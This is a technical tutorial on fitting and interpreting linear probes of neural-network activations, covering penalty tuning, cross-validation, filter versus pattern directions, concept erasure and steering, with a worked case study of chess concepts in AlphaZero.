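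A small validation set makes this choice noisy. With 100 examples, the measured accuracy of a probe that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and neighbouring values of λ will often tie. K-fold cross-validation uses every example for validation once. We divide the examples at random into k equal parts, called folds. For each λ, we fit the probe k times, each time leaving out a different fold and testing the probe on it. We then keep the λ with the best average score. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) describes five or ten folds as the standard in statistics.

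Examples from the same group, such as facts about the same city, should stay in one fold. Otherwise a probe that has memorised the training set scores well on the held-out fold, and cross-validation tends to pick too small a λ.

The winning score is slightly too high as an estimate of accuracy on new data, because it is the best of many noisy scores. A separate test set solves this. If there are too few examples to set any aside, one can use nested cross-validation instead. An outer loop holds out one fold at a time for testing, and an inner cross-validation chooses λ using only the remaining data. A probe fitted to the remaining data with that λ then predicts the held-out fold, so no example influences the λ used to predict it.

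The last step is usually to refit the probe with the chosen λ on all the data except the test set. *Ridge Regression* (2019) compares this with averaging the probes from the separate folds, and also tests a correction for having chosen λ on smaller training sets. If the objective sums the errors over examples, λ needs no correction, because the Gaussian prior from the section on ridge gives λ = σ²/τ², which does not depend on N. If it averages them, λ should shrink in proportion to 1/N. *RAPTOR* averages the errors and adds the validation examples to the training set for the refit, so it multiplies the chosen λ by 0.8, the ratio of the old number of examples to the new one.

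### The leave-one-out formula for ridge

Leave-one-out cross-validation has as many folds as examples. This would normally require N separate fits, but for ridge one fit is enough. The error on example n, when the probe is fitted to all the others, is exactly

(cₙ − ĉₙ) / (1 − hₙ)

Here ĉₙ is the prediction of the probe fitted to all the examples, and hₙ is the n-th diagonal entry of

H = Z(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀ

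plus 1/N for the unpenalised intercept. With λ = 0 this is the OLS shortcut from earlier.

Hastie gives a short proof, due to Golub and others in 1979. Suppose we fit the probe without example n and call its prediction for that example c*. If we then put the example back with c* as its label, the fit stays the same, because the example has zero error and adds nothing to the loss. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so changing the label from c* to its real value cₙ moves the prediction by hₙ(cₙ − c*), to ĉₙ = c* + hₙ(cₙ − c*). Subtracting both sides from cₙ gives cₙ − ĉₙ = (1 − hₙ)(cₙ − c*), and dividing by 1 − hₙ gives the formula.

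In the four-point example, hₙ is the same for every point.

| λ | Squared error, training | hₙ | Squared error, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.75 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.69 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.50 | 0.221 |

At λ = 4 the full fit predicts 0.8 for the first point, whose true value is 1.0. Dividing the error of 0.2 by 0.5 gives a left-out error of 0.4. Fitting only the other three points with λ = 4 predicts 0.6 for the first point, which confirms the 0.4. The left-out error is lowest near λ = 0.3, close to the 0.25 that followed from expecting weights of about 0.2, but four examples are far too few to determine the best λ.

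One singular value decomposition of Z gives hₙ for every λ on the grid, so the whole search takes little more computation than a single fit. Hastie and colleagues prove that as N and d grow together, the λ with the lowest leave-one-out error gives the same test error as the best possible λ.

Treder gives the equivalent formula for larger folds. If e is the list of ordinary errors for the examples in a fold and H_F is the block of H for those examples (including the intercept's contribution), the left-out errors are (I − H_F)⁻¹e. The fold can be any set of examples, so the formula is also exact for leaving out whole countries or documents.

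Logistic probes have no such exact formula. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) describes exact leave-one-out as generally intractable outside special cases like ridge, but proves that several faster approximations approach the right answer in high dimensions. Five- or ten-fold cross-validation is usually good enough for a probe.

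### Why λ is not comparable across papers

Papers define λ in several ways. Hastie adds λ‖w‖² to a sum of losses. Wang and colleagues add it to an average, and *RAPTOR* adds half of it to an average. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a setting C for logistic regression that multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so a larger C means weaker regularisation. With 1,000 examples, all four settings in this table give the same probe:

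| Objective | Setting |
|---|---|
| Summed loss + λ‖w‖² | λ = 4 |
| Average loss + λ‖w‖² | λ = 0.004 |
| Average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖² | λ = 0.008 |
| C × summed loss + ½‖w‖² | C = 0.125 |

The convention for λ can vary even within one paper. In *RAPTOR*'s main experiments, λ corresponds to 1/(CN), but one additional experiment reports λ as 1/C, with values up to 100,000.

The right λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is 10 times larger, λ has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect. So a λ from a paper that standardised its activations is not a useful guide for raw activations.

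### A ridge fit with 500 examples

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a ridge probe with a λ of about 15 million. The researchers were studying whether a language model, Gemma 3 27B, can report that someone has altered its activations. For each of 500 concepts, such as bread, they took the activation at layer 37 for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They added four times the resulting vector to the model's activations, asked whether it detected an injected thought, and recorded how often it said yes in 100 trials. The probe predicted this detection rate from the vector.

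The vectors have 5,376 entries, more than ten per example, so the fit needs a penalty. The researchers used nested cross-validation with five outer and three inner folds to search 25 values of the penalty strength λ, from 0.01 to 100 million. The search selected λ ≈ 1.47 × 10⁷ in every outer fold, and the cross-validated R² was 0.444. The vectors therefore carry information about the detection rate, but the fit leaves more than half of its variance unexplained. A sigmoid output might have done somewhat better, since 63 of the 500 rates were exactly zero.

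The λ is much less extreme than it looks because the vectors are long, averaging 4,664 in length. If the objective sums the squared errors, as ridge regression usually does, λ should be compared with s², the sum of squared activations along a direction. The 500 centred vectors vary in at most 499 directions, and s² averages about 2.2 × 10⁷ across them. Ridge therefore keeps about 60% of the OLS weight in a direction of average variance. If all the vectors were divided by 64, so that a typical entry had a size of about 1, the equivalent λ would be about 3,600.

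The agreement between the outer folds is also less precise than it sounds, because neighbouring values on the grid differ by a factor of 2.6. The wide grid was still a good idea, because one that stopped at a million would have missed the best value.

### Tuned and fixed penalties in RAPTOR

*RAPTOR* tests how much tuning λ helps, using six language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families that range from 3 to 70 billion parameters. It covers six binary concepts, including the sentiment of film reviews, sarcasm in headlines, hate speech and the truth of statements about cities.

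The RAPTOR probe is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty, whose strength λ is chosen separately for every model, layer and concept. The researchers standardised the activations and fitted a probe with each of 100 values of λ to 64% of the examples. They kept the λ that gave the highest accuracy on another 16%, choosing the larger value in a tie. They then refitted the probe to both sets and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated the whole procedure for five random splits.

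The most informative comparison is with the same probe at a fixed λ of 1/N, which is scikit-learn's default (C = 1) and so what many people would get without thinking about the penalty. The other three baselines were the difference in means, with a cut-off halfway between the two means; GCS, which averages over many probe directions; and xRFM, a nonlinear method that also yields a direction. The table shows accuracy averaged over all 36 combinations of model and concept, and its last column shows the median result of a stability test on 18 of them.

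| Method | Accuracy, all layers | Accuracy, best layer | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 81.85% | 86.64% | 0.90 |
| Fixed λ | 78.33% | 83.56% | 0.81 |
| Difference in means | 74.70% | 82.68% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 78.49% | 84.89% | 0.95 |
| xRFM | 81.88% | 86.37% | 0.70 |

Tuning λ raised the average accuracy over layers by 3.52 points, a large gain for changing one number. It also made a linear probe as accurate as a much more elaborate method.

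The gain varied widely between concepts. It was about 6 points for CommonClaim, a set of general-knowledge statements on which no method did well, and 5.4 points for hate speech. It was only 0.8 points for the statements about cities, which the probes classified almost perfectly at their best layers. We would expect this pattern if noisy labels require a larger λ. On the city statements, the fixed λ was about 0.1 points better at the best layer.

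How the data was split mattered as much as the choice between the top two methods. On CounterFact, another set of true and false statements, RAPTOR beat xRFM by 1.94 points at the best layer with a random split, but by only 0.01 points when all statements about the same subject were kept together.

### Stability of the direction

To test stability, the researchers refitted each probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the training and validation data. For RAPTOR, they also chose λ again at each refit. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of refitted directions, ignoring sign, and averaged over pairs and layers. RAPTOR's median of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26° between two refits, and the fixed probe's 0.81 to about 36°. RAPTOR was more stable in 15 of the 18 combinations.

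These angles are large given that any two refits shared about 80% of their examples. Probes fitted to entirely separate samples would probably differ even more. xRFM's score is not quite comparable with the others because its directions were in standardised rather than original coordinates.

*RAPTOR* explains the effect of λ with a simplified model. The activations are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, and the probability of a positive label is a sigmoid of some true weighted sum. One can then split the fitted weight vector into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length r at right angles to it, which is pure noise. With a small λ the probe fits the noise in the labels and r is large. A larger λ reduces r, but it eventually reduces a as well. For two probes fitted to separate samples, the noise parts are almost at right angles to each other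 in high dimensions, so the cosine similarity is approximately

a² / (a² + r²)

If r is half of a, two probes have a similarity of 0.8 with each other, and each has a similarity of 0.89 with the true direction.

The model also predicts that accuracy depends on the number of examples only through the ratio N/d. For the same λ and signal strength, 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions should give the same accuracy as 10,000 in 5,000. The researchers tested this on real activations by varying N at a fixed layer, and found a median correlation of 0.90 between a predictor based on the theory and the actual accuracy. This is fairly weak support, because each correlation came from only six training set sizes and from whichever λ most favoured the theory. More importantly, d never changed within a comparison, so the test cannot distinguish an effect of N/d from an effect of N alone.

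The most stable method in the table was also the least accurate, which the model doesn't explain. In the model, accuracy and stability both depend only on the ratio a/r, so the same λ is best for both. The conflict arises because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A large λ then not only reduces noise but also turns the probe towards the difference in means, which is easy to estimate but ignores correlations between coordinates that would help classification.

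The four-point example has this conflict too. With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the fitted direction typically shifts by about 15° at λ = 0.3, 8° at λ = 4 and 2° at λ = 100. The left-out error is lowest at λ = 0.3, where the direction is the least stable of the three.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found the same pattern in 150 probes on two language models. Changing the training questions changed the probe weights more than it changed the difference in means.

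When examples are scarce, a probe can be highly accurate even if its direction is unstable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fitted probes to 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, where many different boundaries separate the classes. The study therefore used bootstrapping to check the directions. It resampled the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, refitted the probe each time and compared the new direction with the original. It counted a direction as stable if the average cosine similarity was above 0.8. This standard is lenient because a resample contains about 63% of the original pairs on average, and the comparison is with a probe fitted to all of them.

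Stability alone doesn't make a direction useful, since one picked before seeing any data would have a perfect stability score of 1. *RAPTOR* includes a small test of usefulness based on steering, which here meant adding multiples of the probe direction to a model's activations while it wrote about films, to make the text more positive or negative. Another language model rated how strongly the text expressed the intended sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR, even though GCS had the more stable directions. All three averages are low, and they cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every version produced valid text.

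### Calibrated probabilities

A logistic probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the concept is present. For example, about 80% of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.8 should have the concept. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) finds that logistic regression is overconfident when λ is small and underconfident when λ is large. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a λ between these extremes, because doubling w and b changes the probabilities but none of the yes/no decisions.

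Choosing λ by cross-entropy on the validation set takes the probe's confidence into account, but it is a compromise between two kinds of error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the cross-entropy on new data into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that would disappear if each of the probe's outputs were replaced with the correct probability. Refinement error is the rest, and it measures how well the probe separates the classes. They show that, for logistic regression on two normally distributed classes, the two errors are generally lowest at different values of λ. Which error needs the stronger penalty depends on how many directions carry useful information.

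Separation and calibration can be handled one at a time, by choosing λ for the best separation and then fitting a constant that multiplies w on held-out data. In the same model, with classes of equal size, the right constant removes the calibration error completely and leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged. Classes of unequal size also need a new intercept. In one case with half as many dimensions as examples, the two-step method lowered the cross-entropy by 2% compared with choosing λ by cross-entropy, and in other settings by up to 25%. Real logits are not exactly normal within each class, so some calibration error will usually remain.

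This matters for *RAPTOR*'s steering experiments, which used the probe's probability to decide how far to push the activations. The target probability was 0.9999, a logit of 9.2. Starting from a logit of zero, the required push is 9.2 divided by the length of w, so a probe whose w had the same direction but twice the length would need half the push. *RAPTOR* chose λ by accuracy, which does not depend on that length.

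## What the direction of the weight vector means

Researchers often call a fitted probe's weight vector "the concept's direction". That phrase could mean either the weights that best predict the concept from the activations or the average change in the activations when the concept's value changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) calls the first a filter and the second a pattern. Neuroscientists need both. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue has to know which areas a mental function involves, and a pattern is the better guide to that. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals should use a filter, because it needs accurate predictions.

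A probe's weight vector and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the two for its 150 probes and reports a median cosine similarity of 0.30 in a Llama model and 0.23 in a Qwen model, or angles of about 73° and 77°.

### The link between filter and pattern

Finding the pattern means running the regression the other way round, predicting the activations from the concept. We look for the vector a that minimises

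Σₙ ‖(zₙ − z̄) − a(cₙ − c̄)‖²

This splits into d separate regressions with one predictor each, and the slope of each is a covariance divided by a variance:

a = cov(z, c) / var(c)

When the concept value rises by 1, the best linear prediction of the activations moves by a. Computing a requires no matrix inverse, so it works for any number of examples and needs no penalty. For 0/1 labels, a equals the difference between the two class means. As λ grows, the direction of the ridge weights approaches that of a.

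Now let Σ stand for the covariance matrix of the activations. The OLS weights are Σ⁻¹cov(z, c), so

w = var(c) Σ⁻¹a

a = Σw / var(c)

The filter and the pattern have the same direction if the activations vary equally in all directions, or if the pattern is a principal direction. Otherwise, Σ⁻¹ turns the filter towards directions in which the activations vary little. The dot product w·a equals the probe's R² on its training data, so the angle between the filter and the pattern is always below 90°. But the angle can be close to 90° even for a perfect probe if both vectors are long.

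In the four-point example, the pattern is (5.19, 0.37), which lies 4° from the first axis. The variances of the two coordinates are 4 and 0.25. Dividing by them makes the second entry 16 times larger relative to the first, so the OLS weights lie at 49°. Ridge with λ = 4 adds 1 to both variances, so the second entry grows only 4 times relative to the first and the weights lie at 16°.

A change of units also affects the filter and the pattern in opposite ways. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that multiplying a coordinate by 10 multiplies its pattern entry by 10 but divides its weight in an unpenalised probe by 10. To convert from standardised back to original activations, one therefore multiplies each pattern entry by the coordinate's standard deviation and divides each weight by it.

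### Why an unrelated unit can get a large weight

Suppose a network processes film reviews, and two of its units depend on the sentiment c and the length n of a review:

z₁ = c + 2n

z₂ = n

Suppose two units have activations z₁ = c + 2ℓ and z₂ = ℓ, where sentiment c and length ℓ are independent and both have variance 1. The second unit contains no information about sentiment, yet the best probe is z₁ − 2z₂, which equals c exactly. Its weights are (1, −2), while the pattern, which is how much each unit changes with sentiment, is (1, 0). The second unit gets the larger weight because the probe uses it to subtract 2ℓ from z₁. A probe on the first unit alone would have an R² of 0.2.

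Haufe and colleagues give an example with two classes whose means differ in only one coordinate, yet the classifier puts the larger weight on the other coordinate. In a case like this, someone who ranked units by weight to find the "sentiment unit" would pick the wrong one. They could also miss a unit that follows the concept closely, because its weight can be zero if another unit makes it redundant.

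The "noise" that a filter cancels does not have to be random. Pahde and colleagues call it a distractor, which includes any signal unrelated to the label, such as other concepts the network represents.

Multiplying the weights of any linear probe by Σ turns them into a pattern. This is the Haufe transformation, which brain researchers use to interpret their models. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, computes it as the covariance between each brain connection and the model's predictions. The pattern has exactly the direction of cov(z, c) for OLS but only approximately for other probes, because their predictions covary with the activations slightly differently than the labels do. In the four-point example, the OLS, ridge and logistic weights lie at 49°, 16° and 61°, and the transformation brings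 them to 4°, 1° and 7°. For the 150 language-model probes, the median cosine similarity between the pattern and the difference in means was 0.99.

Someone who has the labels can compute cov(z, c) without a probe. The transformation is useful when only the weights and some unlabelled activations are available. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values of the transformed weights, because their sign can depend on arbitrary choices, such as which class is labelled 1.

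### Reading the concept

The filter is by construction the right choice for predicting the concept, provided there are enough data or a suitable penalty to estimate it. The table compares the directions in the four-point example. The R² values are for the training data, after rescaling each probe's output for the best fit. The last column gives the R² of the best linear probe after projecting out the direction, which sets the component of every activation along it to zero.

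| Direction | Angle from first axis | R² along it | R² after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS weights | 49° | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Ridge weights, λ = 4 | 16° | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Pattern | 4° | 0.92 | 0 |

The angle between the OLS weights and the pattern does not alone determine how much worse the pattern will predict. Here they are 45° apart, but using the pattern lowers R² by only 0.06, because the second coordinate hardly varies. In the film-review example, using the pattern lowers R² by 0.8.

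Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, fitted probes for sex and age to an image model trained to recognise individual gorillas in camera-trap pictures. The dataset had 45,232 images, and the test animals appeared in neither the probe's training set nor the model's. For sex, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both reached an AUROC of up to 0.91, while the difference in means reached only 0.77. In the second half of the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine gave nearly the same direction, and changing the ridge penalty moved the AUROC by only 0.008 on average.

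Both classifiers separated the training images perfectly. On separable data, a weakly penalised logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin separator, which a support vector machine is also trained to find, so some agreement between the two is expected. Both are estimates of a filter, so their agreement is weak evidence about how the activations change with an animal's sex.

Nolting and colleagues also compared the logistic direction before and after the model was trained on gorillas. The cosine similarity between the two directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. It could fall even if the pattern had stayed the same, because a filter depends both on the pattern and on how everything else in the activations varies. They also ran a better test, applying each probe to the other model's activations. The probes still worked well in most layers but got worse near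 the output.

### Removing the concept

Researchers sometimes want to delete a concept from the activations, for instance to see whether the network can do its task without it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that projecting out the pattern removes all the information about the concept that a linear probe could use, while projecting out the filter generally does not.

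The proof is short. Projecting out a direction h replaces z with z − h(h·z)/‖h‖², which changes the covariance with the concept to

cov(z, c) − h(h·cov(z, c))/‖h‖²

This is zero only if h is parallel to cov(z, c), the direction of the pattern. Once the covariance is zero, the best OLS weights are all zero. The best logistic regression weights are also zero, because the cross-entropy loss is convex and its gradient is zero at w = 0.

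In the film-review example, projecting out the pattern leaves only the second unit, which carries no information about sentiment. Projecting out the filter leaves the combination 2z₁ + z₂ = 2c + 5n, which still predicts sentiment with an R² of 0.14. In the four-point example, projecting out the OLS weights leaves an R² of 0.76. So a researcher who did this and found the network's behaviour unchanged could wrongly conclude that the network did not use the concept.

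Projecting out the pattern deletes more than necessary, though. It sets the first unit to zero, including the part that reflects length. With centred activations, we can instead subtract

a(u·z)/(u·a)

for some vector u. This also makes the covariance with the concept zero, whatever u is, as long as u·a is not zero. The average squared change to the activations is ‖a‖² uᵀΣu/(u·a)², which is smallest when u is proportional to Σ⁻¹a, the OLS filter. The best linear removal therefore uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and the pattern to subtract it. In the example, it turns the first unit into 2n, with an average squared change of 1 instead of 5. For a single concept, this is what LEACE does, an erasure method that Fel and colleagues also tested.

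Even after the means have become equal, a nonlinear probe that uses squares or products of coordinates can detect the concept if the activations vary more when it is present. Fel and colleagues found that both projection and LEACE can leave this kind of information behind.

### Pattern-based directions in image classifiers

Pahde and colleagues tested filters and patterns in three image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They used three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

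- 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images.
- 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, where the task was to predict age, with extra brightness in 20% of the images from one age group.
- Synthetic pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape.

For each concept, they fitted four filters (lasso, logistic regression, ridge and a support vector machine) and the pattern, then compared these with the change in activations when the concept was added to or removed from an image. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the pattern was closer to this change than the support-vector filter was, but the filter separated the classes better. The pattern's closeness to the change is almost guaranteed, as in the similar test by Dreyer and colleagues, because the "true" direction is itself a difference in activations.

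Their test of model correction is more convincing because it measures accuracy. A classifier trained on the timestamped melanomas learns to use the timestamp as a shortcut. To correct this, they trained the model further with a penalty on the squared gradient of its output along the concept direction, so that moving the activations in that direction would no longer affect the output. They then tested it on images that all had the artefact. The table shows VGG16's accuracy.

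| Direction used in the penalty | Brightened X-rays | Timestamped skin images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50% | 28% |
| Lasso | 55% | 30% |
| Ridge | 61% | 31% |
| Logistic | 63% | 37% |
| Support vector machine | 70% | 36% |
| Pattern | 75% | 69% |

On clean images, the pattern-corrected model was about as accurate as the original. Both scored 78% on X-rays, and on skin images the corrected model scored 80% and the original 82%. The support-vector correction lowered accuracy on X-rays to 69%.

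The results for ResNet18 were mixed. On brightened X-rays, the logistic filter did best at 74%, compared with 67% for the pattern. On timestamped skin images, the pattern reached 73%, compared with 60% for the best filter, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals correlated with the artefact's direction may explain the X-ray result.

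Such correlations are the main weakness of the pattern. In the film-review example, if positive reviews tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5 between sentiment and length, the pattern changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0.5) and includes some length, while the filter remains (1, −2). Matched examples that differ only in the concept, such as the same photograph with and without a timestamp, avoid this problem but are hard to make for most concepts.

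A concept direction can also help test whether a network's output depends on the concept. TCAV computes the derivative of the output along the direction and reports the share of images for which this derivative is positive. A share of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Using a filter as the direction can give the wrong answer. If a network's output were z₂, the length of the review, its gradient would be (0, 1). The dot product of this gradient with the pattern (1, 0) is 0, which is correct, but with the filter it is −2, which would wrongly imply that positive sentiment lowers the output.

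On the synthetic birds, where the classifier has to use the part that defines each class, the pattern got the highest possible score for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the filters did not. For ResNet18, all the directions got the highest possible score. The score was the distance from 0.5, so a direction that consistently gave the wrong sign for the effect would also have got the highest score.

### Steering with the direction

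In theory the pattern is also the better choice for steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the network's output. Suppose we want to raise the probe's prediction by a fixed amount while keeping the activations as typical as possible. If we measure the size of a change δ relative to the spread of the data, as δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, then the smallest change that raises the prediction by that amount is proportional to Σw, which for an OLS probe is the pattern.

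In the four-point example, moving along the OLS weights far enough to raise the prediction by 0.5 changes the second coordinate by 1.42, or 2.8 of its standard deviations. Getting the same increase by moving along the pattern changes the first coordinate by 1.3 standard deviations and the second by 0.4. In the film-review example, moving along the filter changes both length and sentiment, while moving along the pattern changes only sentiment.

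Steering along filters has still worked in practice. Elabid and colleagues, who preferred OLS to ridge for their molecule generator, moved the activations of 50 molecules along the OLS direction for a property, then computed that property for the resulting molecules. The median rose fairly steadily for six properties, including solubility in fat and polar surface area. They did not test ridge weights or patterns in this way, so the experiment does not show that OLS is better than either.

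The choice may have made little difference for this model. If activations vary equally in all directions, OLS, ridge and pattern give the same direction, and the cosine similarity between two OLS weight vectors equals the correlation between the two probes' predictions. The published similarities fit this well. Molecular weight and the number of heavy atoms have a correlation of 0.95, and their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.94. For carbon saturation and the number of aromatic rings, the figures are −0.67 and −0.68. The generator's training also pushed its activations towards a standard normal distribution, which has equal variance in all directions. Language-model activations are distributed very differently, so the result is weak evidence about steering them with OLS weights.

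A probe that predicts a property accurately may not steer it reliably either. In another generator that Elabid and colleagues trained, a probe predicted the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors with an R² of 0.76. Moving along the probe's weight vector increased the number of acceptors at first, but moving further reduced it.

Nolting and colleagues steered their gorilla model along the logistic direction, pushing each picture's activations towards the opposite sex, and checked which other gorilla was then most similar according to the model. In 24% of cases the match changed from an animal of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with under 4% for random directions. Fewer than 1% of the steered pictures fell outside the normal range of the model's outputs, but much stronger pushes moved nearly all of them outside it. For age, steering had a substantial effect only at strengths that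 also pushed many pictures out of range. They did not steer along the difference in means, which predicted sex less well, so it is unclear whether that direction would have changed sex more cleanly.

A single direction may also not work everywhere in activation space. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, studied a model that summarises satellite data for each location in 64 numbers. They fitted ridge probes for properties such as rainfall and elevation to the whole mainland United States, to regions, and to the 100 nearest neighbours of individual locations. The directions differed substantially from place to place, and vector arithmetic with them gave poor results. Some of this variation may come from the probes, because local fits of 64 weights to 100 examples are noisy, and a filter changes direction whenever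 the local covariance changes, even if the pattern stays the same. Comparing local patterns would help separate these explanations.

The difference in means, or cov(z, c) for a continuous concept, is therefore a sensible first choice for steering, especially with matched examples. It is also more stable than probe weights. For the 150 language-model probes, the median cosine similarity between the two least similar refits was 0.99 for the difference in means and 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights. But a more stable direction does not always steer better, as *RAPTOR*'s steering test showed.

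These experiments do not settle whether filters or patterns steer better. Comparing them at equal length would favour the OLS filter, because no other direction of the same length changes the probe's prediction as much. A fairer test would be to push along each direction until the concept in the output changed by the same amount, then compare how much else changed.

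## A complete study: chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so any human chess concepts in its network must have come from its own play. McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes to find out which concepts the network represents, at which layers, and from what point in its training. They released the study in 2021 and published a revised version in PNAS in 2022.

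### Positions and concepts

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result between −1 and 1. McGrath and colleagues trained it for a million steps and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They probed the network without the search, after each of its 20 main layers.

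Computer programs generated the labels. Some concepts were parts of the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The function scores a position for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features, and combines these scores into a total. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether the player to move has a pawn pinned to the king.

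McGrath and colleagues took all the positions from human games and used the same ones for every checkpoint. If they had used AlphaZero's own games, a change in a probe's score could have come from a change in the positions.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" calls sparsity essential because each layer has 16,384 activations. But with 100,000 training positions for continuous concepts and at least 50,000 for binary ones, a mild ridge penalty would probably have been enough. Even plain OLS would score about 0.76 on a continuous concept with a best possible R² of 0.80, and the binary training sets are too large for random labels to be linearly separable.

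### The two objectives

For continuous concepts, the probe minimises

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ|b|

and for binary concepts

(1/N) Σₙ (σ(w·zₙ + b) − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ|b|

McGrath and colleagues chose λ separately for each probe on the validation set, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts and from 0.01 and 0.1 for binary ones. Such short grids can easily miss the best value. The same λ also penalises some probes more heavily than others, because multiplying a concept's values by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. Concepts with a smaller spread therefore get sparser probes.

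Penalising the intercept is unusual, but it does little harm to the continuous probes. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero shows that the average prediction differs from the average label by at most λ/2, here 0.005. The penalty can do more harm to the binary probes. AlphaZero's activations are never negative, so a probe that relies on units that are active when the concept is present needs a negative intercept to put its cut-off between the classes, and the penalty pulls that intercept towards zero.

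The squared error through a sigmoid is harder to justify. It tolerates wrong labels, but that helps little here because a program that computes whether a king is in check makes few mistakes. McGrath and colleagues also attribute any difference in score between layers to the activations. This is correct for the continuous probes but only approximately correct for the binary ones, because their loss is not convex.

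The lasso penalty probably matters more than either of these choices. For a balanced binary concept, with all weights starting at zero, raising the weight on one unit lowers the squared error at a rate of one eighth of the difference in the unit's mean activation between the two classes, while the penalty grows at a rate of λ. The weight therefore stays at zero unless the two means differ by more than 8λ, which is 0.08 for the smaller λ.

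McGrath and colleagues describe how a sparsity penalty could make a probe miss a concept that the network represents. Suppose each of 64 units, one per square, is active exactly when the player can capture the opponent's queen on that square. The sum of the units then predicts the concept perfectly. But if an active unit has a value of 1 and the queen is equally likely to be on any square, each unit's mean differs by only 1/64, or about 0.016, between positions with and without a capture, and the penalty keeps every weight at zero. If the queen is on some squares much more often than others, the probe may use only those squares and miss captures elsewhere. In practice the probes predicted queen captures very well, so AlphaZero's signal must be stronger or more concentrated than in this example.

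### What the controls rule out

For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw board input, the chess counterpart of text-based baselines for language models, and to the network with its random initial parameters. For many concepts, both sets of probes scored poorly, so the trained network had made those concepts easier to predict.

The untrained network matters as a control because even random layers can make a concept easy to predict. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, used the same kind of probe on a network that plays on a 6×6 board. The probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate at the start of training.

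The third control replaced the concept with a random number for each position, and the probes scored zero everywhere. This is a weak test, because nothing can predict a fresh random number for an unseen position. A score of zero shows only that no information leaked from the training set to the test set. Hewitt and Liang's random tags were a more demanding control, because a probe could do well on them by memorising.

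The raw board comparison has a subtler problem. McGrath and colleagues found that one side's piece count was easy to predict from the raw board and from every layer, while the difference between the two sides' counts became predictable only with training. But the raw input has a separate 0/1 entry for each type of piece on each square, so both quantities are exact weighted sums of the input, and an OLS probe could predict either without error.

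The lasso penalty explains why the material difference is harder to probe than one side's total. With the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, the absolute weights needed to compute the difference exactly add up to about 2,650. Even at λ = 0.003 this gives a penalty of about 8, whereas always guessing the mean gives a loss equal to the variance of the concept. The exact probe therefore has a higher loss than guessing the mean unless the difference has a standard deviation above 2.8 pawns. One side's total ranges from 39 at the start of the game to almost nothing in some endgames, so its variance is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

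The bishop pair is a similar case. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites it as a concept that is clearest very late in training, in AlphaZero's middle and late layers. But a player has the pair when they have two bishops, leaving aside rare promotions, so a linear probe could detect it from the raw board by giving the player's bishops a weight of 1 on every square and setting the cut-off at 1.5. A rising score here means that the network has gathered this already available information into a few strong units.

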